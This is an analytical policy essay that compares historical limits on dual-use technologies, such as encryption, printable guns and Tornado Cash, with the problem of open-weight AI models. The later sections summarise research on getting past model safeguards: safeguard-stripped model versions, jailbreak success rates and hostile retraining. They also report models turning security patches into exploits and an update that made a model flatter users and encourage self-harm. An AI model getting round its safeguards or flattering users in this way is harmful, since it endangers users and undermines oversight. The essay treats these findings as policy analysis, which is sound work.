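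Recoveries of untraceable guns in California fell by 17 percent in 2025 and by 37 percent since 2021, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). The printer law did not exist yet, so a more likely cause is tighter regulation of kits. A 2022 federal rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025, requires many kits to carry serial numbers and their sellers to follow the same rules as other gun dealers. However, firearm homicides in California also fell by 19 percent in 2025, so police may have found fewer of these guns partly because there was less gun crime.

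The limits on kits were easier to enforce than those on files because a kit is a physical product from a company that regulators can locate. But if kits become harder to buy, some people may print parts instead. The rise in printed guns is consistent with this, although printers also became cheaper and better over the same period.

### Sanctions on Tornado Cash

Ethereum is a shared public record, kept on thousands of computers, of payments in a cryptocurrency called ether. Anyone can follow money from one account to another. Tornado Cash breaks this trail by mixing many people's deposits:

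1. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, and keeps a secret number linked to it.
2. The program holds it in a pool with other deposits of the same size.
3. Later, from a new account, the user supplies a mathematical proof that they know the secret for one of the deposits, without revealing which one.
4. The program pays 10 ether to the new account and records a code that prevents a second withdrawal.

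If the pool holds 1,000 deposits, an observer with no other information has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing which deposit a withdrawal came from. The program runs on Ethereum itself, and in 2020 its developers gave up their ability to change or stop its main pools.

Some people used Tornado Cash for lawful privacy, for example to donate to a cause without revealing their savings. Criminals used it too. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million. Americans could no longer lawfully use it without permission. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, removed the project, and several companies blocked access to it or froze funds linked to it. GitHub restored the code after the Treasury explained that Americans could still copy, publish and discuss it.

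The program kept running, but far fewer people used it. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that deposits fell by 68 percent in the 30 days after the sanctions. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found a lasting fall in transaction volume and the variety of users. The drop was too sudden to be caused mainly by cryptocurrency prices, though they also affect these figures.

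Use of Tornado Cash partly recovered while the sanctions were still in force. People deposited about $1.9 billion in the first half of 2024, more than in all of 2023. The tracing firm Elliptic reported that North Korean hackers had returned to Tornado Cash that spring, after American authorities seized another mixing service the hackers had been using. The authorities could shut that service down because, unlike Tornado Cash, it had operators who controlled it.

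In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. A 1977 law allowed the Treasury to block the property of foreign people and organisations, but the court held that a program nobody can own, change or keep others from using is not property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. The ruling depended on the law's wording, so Congress could still give the Treasury the power to block such programs.

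Governments also prosecuted the developers. This is policing rather than restriction, although it may discourage others from writing similar programs. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. The jury could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to break sanctions. A third developer, Roman Semenov, faces American charges but has not been arrested.

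Supporters of the prosecutions argue that the developers knew criminals were using the program and continued to profit from it. Critics reply that the developers never held users' money and could not have stopped a particular withdrawal. The strength of each argument depends largely on what the developers still controlled. They could not change the pools, but they ran the website most people used to access the pools and could have added checks there.

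### Which aims did the measures achieve?

| Measure | Erased copies | Slowed spread or use | Kept mainstream firms from offering the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption export controls | No | Somewhat, outside the United States | Largely, in exported products until 2000 |
| Clipper chip | Not an aim | No | Briefly, in one AT&T product |
| Limits on gun files | No | Perhaps slightly | Partly, though some websites had already banned them |
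| Printer-blocking laws | Not an aim | No results yet | No results yet |
| Tornado Cash sanctions | No | Yes, especially at first | Largely, while they lasted |

Governments can influence large companies more easily than anonymous users because companies have assets to lose and lawyers who advise against the risk. How much it helps to keep companies away from a tool depends on how the tool works. A printable gun design works as well for one person as for a million, so a criminal who finds a copy loses nothing if respectable websites refuse to host it. Tornado Cash hides money better when many people use it. After sanctions drove lawful users away, large criminal deposits had fewer others to hide among, so the program became less useful even to people who ignored the sanctions.

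## What decided whether the technology itself was restricted?

Governments put general limits only on technologies with few lawful users, and usually only when officials also wanted control for reasons of their own. The severity of the crime did not predict the response well. These patterns are rough because they come from 17 cases, 11 of them purely American.

### The cases side by side

In the table's last column, a general limit is one that applied to most or all private users of a technology, and a partial limit is one that applied to one device, use or kind of content. "Registered" means almost anyone could use the technology after identifying themselves. "Open" means governments relied mainly on policing, insurance and hardening. Registration is formally a restriction too, but it excluded far fewer people than the other limits.

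In November 1988, Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that spread between computers on the internet by guessing passwords and exploiting a known flaw. *The Generative Internet* (Zittrain, 2006) puts the number of machines affected at between 1,000 and 6,000. Computer scientists at Berkeley coordinated free repairs within days, and a court sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. People could still connect a computer to the internet without a licence afterwards.

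| Case | Severity of harm | Lawful users when the crime appeared | Chokepoint | Separable component | Who bore the loss | Cost of hardening | State's own interest in control | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French optical telegraph, 1837 | Low | Almost none | State towers | None | Other bond traders | Moderate: slower messages | High: fear of revolt | General limit |
| American post, 1872–95 | Moderate | General public, unorganised | Post office | Lottery mail | Fraud victims | High: sealed letters | Low | Partial limit |
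| American amateur radio, 1912 | Low | Thousands, loosely organised | None | None | Ships and the navy | High: new equipment | High: naval messages | General limit |
| American cars, 1919–34 | High | Millions, well organised | Weak: robbers stole cars | None | Owners, banks, insurers | Low, but locks were weak | Low | Registered |
| American machine guns, 1934 | High per attack | Very few | Colt | The gun itself | Victims of gangs | High: many targets | Moderate: a charge against gangsters | Partial limit |
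| American pistols, 1934 | High | Many, well organised | Weak | None | Victims of shootings | High: many targets | Moderate | Open under federal law |
| American telephones, 1961–76 | Low | Almost every household | AT&T | Blue box | AT&T | Very high | Low | Partial limit in some states |
| American airliners, 1961–73 | High | Millions of passengers, organised airlines | Airports | Weapons | Passengers, later airlines | Low per passenger | Low | Open, with searches |
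| Internet computers, 1988 | Moderate | About 60,000 machines, mostly institutional | None | None | Universities | Low: free repairs | Low | Open |
| American encryption exports, 1990s | Feared more than seen | Few at first, then organised firms | Large software firms | None | Unclear | Encryption is itself hardening | High: intelligence | General limit |
| Cards and bank transfers, since 1970 | Moderate | Nearly every adult | Banks | None | Customers, later banks | Moderate | Low | Open, with refunds |
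| Prepaid phones, since the 2000s | High | Billions, unorganised | Operators | None | Extortion and fraud victims | Unclear | High: tracing callers | Registered in most countries |
| Ships off Somalia, 2008–13 | High | About 20,000 voyages a year, organised owners | Gulf of Aden | None | Crews, owners, insurers | High in total, affordable per voyage | Moderate: trade | Open |
| Computers hit by ransomware | High | Almost everyone | Weak | Ransom payments | Victims and insurers | Moderate: backups | Moderate | Open, with limits on some payments |
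| Printable gun files, since 2013 | High per attack, few guns so far | Few, backed by gun groups | Weak | None | Victims of shootings | Unproven: printer filters | Moderate | General limit in some states |
| Tornado Cash, 2022 | High | Few, loosely organised | Main website | None | Theft victims | Unclear | High: North Korea | General limit |
| British SIM farms, 2026 | Moderate | Few firms, organised broadcasters | Weak: online sellers | The device itself | Fraud victims and banks | Low: message limits | Low | Partial limit |

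### Did the worst crimes bring the strictest limits?

Severity does not explain the response, because the deadliest crimes mostly did not lead to the strictest limits. Somali pirates tortured captives and hijackers threatened to crash an airliner into a nuclear plant, but shipping and air travel stayed open. The three technologies with the least severe crime (the French telegraph, amateur radio and the telephone) were all limited in some way. The clearest evidence is the 1934 firearms bill. Congress dropped pistols from it, although criminals used them far more often than the weapons that stayed in the bill.

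The severity of the harm did affect how far governments took a response they had already chosen. American airport searches, for example, expanded from selected passengers to all passengers once hijackers endangered people on the ground.

Governments may respond more to harm they fear than to harm that has already happened. That would help explain the limits on encryption and gun files, which came before criminals had made much use of either. But people often infer how much officials feared a technology from how strictly they limited it, and a theory that relies on such evidence can't be proved wrong.

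### Did lawful users protect a technology?

The number of lawful users is a much better guide to whether governments restricted a technology. Eight of the technologies had few lawful users when the crime appeared, and governments put general or partial limits on seven of them. They put no general limit on any of the nine widely used technologies.

How well users were organised mattered, as well as how many there were. Motor clubs defeated a proposal to require speed limiters in Cincinnati, and the National Rifle Association helped get pistols removed from the 1934 firearms bill. Prepaid phones have far more users than cars had in the 1920s, but those users have no comparable lobby, and most countries made them register. Motorists had to register too, even though cars were widely used. Wide use seems to protect people from losing access to a technology, but not from having to identify themselves.

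The internet of 1988 is the exception because it had few users but was not restricted. Those users were mostly universities and research centres, which could repair the damage themselves.

Changes over time are more convincing than comparisons between technologies. France relaxed its limits on the telegraph, and the United States relaxed its limits on encryption, after lawful demand had grown. Other things changed in both cases, but the limits moved in the direction this explanation predicts.

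A sceptic could reply that governments partly determine how many people use a technology, as France did. A small number of users may therefore explain why a law met little resistance, but not why the government wanted it.

### Did officials want control anyway?

In five cases, officials had a strong reason to want control besides stopping the crime. French ministers feared revolt, the American navy wanted clear airwaves, intelligence agencies wanted to read foreign messages, the US Treasury wanted to isolate North Korea, and many governments wanted to be able to trace any caller. The first four cases ended in general limits, and the last ended in registration. The limits on gun files were the only general limits imposed without an equally strong reason besides stopping the crime.

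Once a government has restricted something, people can easily attribute a motive to its conduct in hindsight. The French and radio cases are the least open to this mistake, because the motive was visible before the event that supposedly provoked the law.

### Does a restriction need a chokepoint or a separable component?

Governments often restrict technologies that have no chokepoint. Lawmakers restricted transmitters even though American amateurs were building them at home in 1912, and gun files even though New Jersey cannot find everyone who has a copy. Chokepoints also do not always lead to restrictions. Governments used airports to search passengers and banks to refund victims, but left flights and payments open to everyone. A chokepoint makes both hardening and restriction easier to enforce, so it is a better guide to whether a measure will work than to which measure a government will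 choose.

A restriction doesn't require a separable component either, since encryption and Tornado Cash were restricted without one. But having one mattered a great deal when a technology was widely used. Apart from registration, the limits on the post and the telephone applied to lottery mail, fraudsters' addresses, gambling lines and blue boxes, which most users could do without. Airport searches similarly kept weapons off planes while letting passengers board.

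Governments can misjudge what is separable, however, as Britain did with broadcasters' equipment and Canada with the Flipper Zero.

### What did dramatic events change?

Dramatic events often affected when a government acted. The French law followed the Bordeaux trial within months, the Radio Act followed the Titanic, and universal airport searches followed the Southern Airways hijacking.

The events themselves had less influence on what governments chose. Congress did not restrict pistols the year after a gunman used one to attack Roosevelt. Amateur radio contributed little to the loss of life on the Titanic, but amateurs still lost most of the useful wavelengths. The Morris program shocked people who ran computers on the internet, but no restriction followed.

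Events probably speed up plans that officials already have. The airport searches are a partial exception, because the airlines had blocked such a rule for years and the hijacking weakened their power to block it. Historians also tend to connect a law to the most memorable event before it, which makes events look more important than they were.

### Collingridge and the problem of acting early

David Collingridge gave the best-known general account of the timing of technology control in 1980. He argued that governments can easily control a technology while it is new, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects become evident only once people have deployed the technology widely and built it into economic life. By then, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in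 *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). He called this later condition entrenchment.

Some cases fit well. Congress regulated radio early and misjudged which wavelengths would be valuable. AT&T needed about a decade to replace the signalling system that blue boxes exploited. By 1923 it was clear that cars killed people, but motorists had become strong enough to defeat a proposal for speed limiters.

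Other cases, however, show that the age of a technology matters less than how much its users would have to give up. Private owners of machine guns were still rare in 1934, more than a decade after the Thompson gun went on sale. Airport searches began within weeks of the government's order, although millions of people were already flying. Europe required immobilisers about a century after the first cars. The searches and immobilisers succeeded despite coming late because they added something to the technology without taking away anything important, so existing users had little reason to object.

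*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and power. Collingridge thought some control was possible, and Genus and Stirling describe his advice to keep several options open, prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, and proceed in small steps. They also criticise him for not explaining how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would gain influence over it. This gap is serious because the outcome in many of these cases depended on which users had organised.

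### Zittrain and the locked-down device

Zittrain, a law professor, was interested in technologies that strangers can build on without permission, which he called generative. Looking back in *The Future of the Internet* (2015), he noted that the makers of personal computers had no say in which programs ran on them. He expected this openness to cause its own decline:

1. Anyone can write a program for a computer, including criminals.
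2. Attacks become common enough to frighten ordinary customers.
3. Customers switch to devices that run only what the manufacturer allows.
4. Regulators, who had been unwilling to lock down personal computers themselves, can now ask the manufacturer to block things.

Google's new rules for Android phones are a good test. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that since 30 September 2026, apps from participating stores have had to come from verified developers to be installed on certified devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) describes the next stage, due in January 2027. In *Android developer verification*, Google justified the change by reporting over 90 times more malware from apps installed from outside sources than on its own Play store.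 Google has a commercial interest in that comparison, and a count of malware does not show how many people it harmed.

Security problems did lead to tighter control here, as Zittrain predicted, but Google imposed the rules itself, and there is little sign that customers asked for them. The rules also allow exceptions. In *Android developer verification*, Google's Forsythe (2026) says that students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 20 devices without showing official identification. Other users can install unverified apps through a special process, which Simons says includes a 24-hour wait. Because Google set the rules, they are hardening and not a legal restriction, though the effect on a developer who has to prove his identity may be much the same.

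Zittrain's account fits the older cases less well. American regulators opened the telephone network to other companies' equipment in 1968, while callers were still exploiting the network's weakness.

Grimmelmann and Ohm (2010), in *Dr. Generative*, object that no system is fully open, and that restricting one part of a system can make the whole more open. The Apple II, Zittrain's example of a generative computer, came ready assembled, which restricted tinkering with the hardware but let many more people write software. The iPhone, his example of a closed device, had an app store with three billion downloads by the time they wrote. If they are right, one has to ask what people can still do with all the devices they have, not only whether a device has become more locked down.

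### Moral panics

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the idea of a moral panic famous in 1972 with a study of British newspapers' alarm about fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. *On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) summarises the standard account, in which a panic involves concern, hostility towards a stereotyped group, broad agreement and an exaggerated sense of the threat, and tends to appear and fade quickly. Garland adds that the controls a panic produces can last long after it ends.

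Machine guns partly fit this description. Newspapers had made the gangster a familiar villain, machine guns accounted for few killings, and the register of them has lasted for over 90 years. Radio amateurs were also blamed after the Titanic sank, largely unfairly. But the encryption controls did not result from public outcry, and Britain banned SIM farms after a consultation that drew only 50 responses.

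In France in 1837, a minister had to push the law through against divided opinion. This doesn't fit any of the three explanations in *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) of who drives a panic: the general public, an elite that wants to distract people, or groups in the middle of society with a cause to promote.

The problem with this approach is that someone has to decide what reaction would have been proportionate. Garland mentions the historian Philip Jenkins, who set out to debunk fears about child pornography on the internet and concluded that the problem was real and neglected. A strong reaction may be a response to a serious problem. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, applies the approach to computers and the internet. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* cites research on privacy fears that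 faded as people got used to portable cameras and later drones. But fears can also fade because laws and habits changed in response to them, so the fading does not prove that they were groundless.

### Interest groups

Juma (2016), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, argued that economic worries often lie behind stated fears about health, safety and morals. He told The Conversation that people "resist loss" rather than novelty itself. When mechanical refrigeration appeared in the 19th century, it alarmed the ice industry and set off a debate about safety, according to TWAS, a science academy for developing countries.

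Radio is the best example among the 17 cases of organised interests benefiting from restriction, because the navy and commercial stations gained the wavelengths that amateurs lost. In most of the other cases, organised interests such as motor clubs, gun owners, airlines and software firms tried to block or weaken limits. Pressure from interest groups therefore explains why governments dropped limits better than it explains why they adopted them.

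This explanation is also too easy to confirm. Almost any law helps or hurts some group, so a historian who looks for an interest will find one. The explanation is informative only if it also accounts for defeats, such as the airlines' failure in 1973 to stop universal searches, which they had prevented for years.

### Which restrictions lasted?

Governments later loosened three of the five general limits. France opened its telegraph to the public in 1850, the United States stopped restricting most encryption exports in 2000, and the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in 2025. The first two limits had hindered growing lawful demand, and the third ended after a court ruled against the Treasury.

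Congress tightened partial limits when the things they restricted had few defenders. It extended the lottery ban in 1895 after ticket sellers had switched to express companies, repaired the machine-gun register in 1968 after the Supreme Court had weakened it, and froze the supply of legal machine guns in 1986. But after states began running lotteries, Congress exempted state-run lotteries from the ban in 1975.

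A court defeat did not always end a restriction, and whether the legislature still wanted the restriction mattered more. Judges undermined radio licensing in the 1920s, but Congress passed a stronger law in 1927. Mexico's Supreme Court struck down one phone register in 2022, but the government started another in 2026.

Whether restrictions worked seems to have mattered little. Phone registration spread without good evidence that it reduced crime, and Mexico returned to it twice after repealing its first register.

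Collingridge's warning about decisions that are hard to reverse also applies to restrictions. The weak settings that the American encryption rules had encouraged were still in use 15 years after the rules were repealed.

### Which restrictions reduced crime?

The evidence for every restriction in the table is weaker than the evidence for immobilisers or airport searches. The 1934 act probably reduced machine-gun crime, but nobody can say by how much. Lottery sellers changed carriers, foreign firms supplied encryption, and criminals went back to Tornado Cash before the sanctions ended. Zittrain gives another example, the 1998 American law against tools for breaking copy protection. By 2006 it had led to only a handful of cases, and people could copy music and films about as easily as before.

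Criminals could switch to a substitute most easily when it was cheap or came from abroad. Machine guns were expensive to make and had few suppliers, which may be why the law restricting them worked better than most.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to restrictions. Carmakers introduced immobilisers one model at a time, so their effects were easier to evaluate than those of a national ban, which usually starts everywhere at once.

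### How much can 17 cases show?

The table lists seven factors that might explain whether a technology was restricted. Even if each were rated only high or low, there would be 128 combinations, and 17 cases can cover at most 17 of them. Several factors also tend to occur together. The French telegraph, for example, had few users, a chokepoint and a nervous government, so that case alone can't show which of these mattered most.

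The coding is also open to dispute, since anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case ended. The table counts encryption as having few lawful users, but by the mid-1990s millions of people had a web browser that used it. If encryption were counted as widely used, it would be the table's first case of a general limit on a widely used technology. SIM farms and machine guns count as having few lawful users only because the table lists them separately from ordinary phones and other guns. These choices make lawful use look like a better predictor than it may be.

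The negative findings are the most secure. A few clear exceptions are enough to show that severity alone does not decide the response, and the table has many. The claim that lawful users matter is plausible and has some support from changes over time, but a handful of new cases, quite possibly from other political systems, could overturn it. Zittrain pointed out in 2006 that China and Saudi Arabia made internet providers censor material, while most Western governments required much less of them.

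Every technology in the table also became useful enough for criminals to exploit it and for somebody to write about it. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) warns that people underestimate how often societies have held a technology back, because abandoned projects leave few traces. It lists an early Soviet version of the internet and dozens of nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, most of which they gave up. It also describes how people in England went centuries without building mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

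## How do open-weight models differ from earlier networks?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't see who uses them, ban anyone, repair the copies or take them back. Telephone companies, banks and airlines kept comparable powers over their networks. Open-weight models also have many lawful users, and in that respect they resemble cars more than machine guns. The comparison with cars works well for fraud, but less well for hacking and badly for biological weapons.

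### What happens after a developer publishes weights

A release usually goes like this:

1. The developer uploads the weights to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, with a licence that sets out what people may do with them.
2. People download the weights and run the model on their own computers or on rented ones. Companies also run it and sell access to customers.
3. Some users train the model further, for example on legal documents, and upload the new version.
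4. Others download that version, change it again and share the result.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models. One of the best known, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had over 3 million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Download counts don't measure the number of users, since one firm may download a model many times and serve thousands of people with it.

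Publishing weights can make commercial sense. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling its model Kimi K3, because it had too little computing power to serve them. Publishing the weights would let other organisations run K3 on their own machines (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

The best open models are too big for an ordinary laptop. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and these would fill 320 gigabytes even at one byte each. A criminal who wants a model of this size has to buy expensive hardware, rent it, or use a company that hosts the model. This obstacle doesn't last long, because smaller models catch up. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, records the group's August 2025 finding that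 models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

### What the developer gives up

| Power over misuse | Closed model | Open-weight model on someone else's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The developer can look through requests for signs of crime | The developer sees nothing |
| Account bans | The developer can shut out an offender | The offender needs no account |
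| Updates | A repair reaches every user at once | Users can keep the old version |
| Recall | The developer can withdraw the model | Existing copies go on working |

In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored the previous version. It could not have withdrawn a faulty version of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from people who had already downloaded it.

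*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release. A licence can forbid misuse, but the developer may never learn who broke it. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

Safeguards fail on both open and closed models, but to different degrees. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. This kind of comparison understates the problem with open models because it tests only whether a user can persuade the model to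 help. As NIST (2026) points out, people who run an open model themselves can get round its safeguards however well it resists persuasion.

Lawful users benefit from the same lack of control. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can examine how the model works. The developer can't change or discontinue the version the hospital relies on, but any power to take the weights back from criminals would let it withdraw them from the hospital too.

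Private copies also leave the police with no network to watch. The American post office could return a swindler's letters, and a telephone company could cut off a bookmaker's line, because both offenders had to keep using the network. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the model offline. But the crime itself usually has to pass through other systems. A scam text needs a mobile operator, a stolen payment needs a bank, and a hacker has to reach the victim's computers. Police and companies can act at those points without knowing which model the offender used.

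### Users, chokepoints and criminal versions

Older technologies with many organised lawful users mostly escaped general limits, and open-weight models now have such users. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hosting company Fireworks processes over 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March 2026. Start-ups, teachers and public bodies also use open models, which governments in Europe, China and the United States have promoted.

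Each of the four possible chokepoints has a gap. Hosting sites can delete a model, but they struggle to find every version that breaks their rules, and anyone with a copy can post it elsewhere. Cloud firms can check who rents their computers and what customers do with hosted models, but they have no control over a machine in an offender's home.

AI chips are concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. Limits on chips can slow the training of new models, but they do much less to stop a criminal from running an existing one, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing power.

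The developers are the strongest chokepoint, because few organisations can train a leading model and each must decide whether to publish it. But they are in rival countries. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open models, and American companies such as Amazon publish weights too. In 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety tests. Within weeks of the model's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable tests, according to Özcan and colleagues. One developer's caution may therefore delay the open release of such models only briefly.

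Versions altered specifically for crime are the closest thing open-weight models have to a separable component. Researchers have found text models built for malicious tasks and image models altered to produce child sexual abuse material. Banning these versions would barely affect lawful users, but an offender could easily get around the ban by making another from the ordinary model. By contrast, an offender whose blue box was destroyed was left with only a telephone.

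Victims of crimes committed with open-weight models usually bear the losses, sometimes along with their banks and insurers. The developer could often have prevented some of these losses more cheaply than anyone else, but only before releasing the model. Making the developer pay for later crimes would therefore influence only what it releases and how it prepares the model.

### How far do open models trail closed ones?

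Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time. They take an open model's test score and count the days since a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. Kimi still led the open models on 3 December, so by then the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

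The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so measuring it on release day understates how far behind open models usually are.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones tend to be longer for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, tested two open models. Each had five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require an expert. Each also attacked a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the separate tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the network attack, it matched closed models released almost seven months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on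 cyber* reported a similar gap for GLM-5.3.

Other figures come from Epoch AI's index of general ability and from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. Digital Watch reports CAISI's results in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI also tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three harder simulated networks and reported the results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

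| Source | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months on average |
| CAISI, from Digital Watch | Tested April 2026 | General, DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
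| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| AISI | 8 December 2026 | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from Claude Mythos 5 in June to open weights in November |

The estimates differ partly because they use different models and tests. CAISI's eight-month estimate covers one model, while Epoch AI's averages follow the most capable open models at any time. A developer can also prepare a model for well-known public tests, which would make the gap look smaller. All the estimates are based on released models, but as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

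The risk from open-weight models can grow even if they stay equally far behind closed models, because both kinds keep improving. On AISI's 32-step network, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average in June. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that a month later Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American closed models averaged 28.5 steps. By November, the newest open model performed about as well on networks with stronger defences as the best closed model had in June. The 32-step network had no active defenders and did not penalise easily detected behaviour, so completing it shows that a model can attack small, weakly protected firms but is little evidence that it can attack well-defended ones.

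Open models can also be cheaper to use. An attempt on the 32-step network cost about $85 with the closed models AISI compared and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

### How much time does the gap give defenders?

If a closed model can find a flaw in a widely used program today, an open model will probably be able to find it in a few months. Defenders with access to the closed model can look for the flaw first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In late August Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind.

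Finding a flaw is only the first step. Suppose defenders find one in April, the software's maker publishes a repair in June, and a hospital installs it in November. If a capable open model arrives at the end of August, the hospital is exposed for two months even though the defenders had a head start.

Publishing a repair can help attackers by showing where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox repairs that the browser's maker had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Software makers can respond by shortening the delay between publishing a repair and delivering it, which doesn't require restricting the model.

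Organisations with old equipment will find it harder to keep up. According to CyberScoop, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) listed old systems, slow patching, unnecessary internet connections and weak access controls among the weaknesses that AI will exploit. A few months is long enough to patch a browser but much too short to replace a hospital's computers, so defenders can't rely on the gap alone.

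### What can developers do before publishing?

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtering greatly reduced what the models knew about biological threats, and thousands of steps of further training did not restore that knowledge. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

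In the same experiment, however, the filter threw out many harmless documents, and a model that had never learned about biological threats could still answer questions about them when someone supplied a textbook or scientific paper. How well filtering works may also depend on how carefully the developer does it. Wallace and colleagues found that one version of filtering made little difference to gpt-oss. Filtering appears to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or general habits such as refusing harmful requests. Nobody yet knows whether it can remove the knowledge needed to attack computers while keeping the knowledge needed to defend them, since the two largely overlap.

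Tamper resistance means training a model so that later changes do not easily bring back a dangerous ability. Many developers of these methods have reported resistance to thousands of examples of hostile retraining, but outside testers have defeated even the best within several hundred steps. Methods that hold out longer tend to make the model worse at ordinary work. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so tamper resistance might discourage a casual criminal but would need to be far stronger to stop a determined one.

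A developer can also test the model as a criminal would use it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version for malicious tasks and concluded that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than models already available. As of March 2026, gpt-oss was apparently the only leading open-weight model with a published test of this kind.

OpenAI's comparison is an estimate of marginal risk, a measure that is weak when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose ten releases each add 5 percent to what criminals could do before. Each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but together the releases add 63 percent. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, although someone would have to decide where to set it.

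Staged access gives a model to a small group before everyone else. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it in controlled conditions. This gave the partners time to look for flaws and Z.ai time to strengthen its safeguards. But many organisations need months to install patches, and Fasano and colleagues could still get round the safeguards a month after the release.

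More technical forms of staged access are further from practical use. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, but constant communication with those servers slows the model down, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing part. The developer could also publish an encrypted model that runs only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current such methods handle models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than GLM-5.3 has.

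### Are open weights like cars, encryption or weapons?

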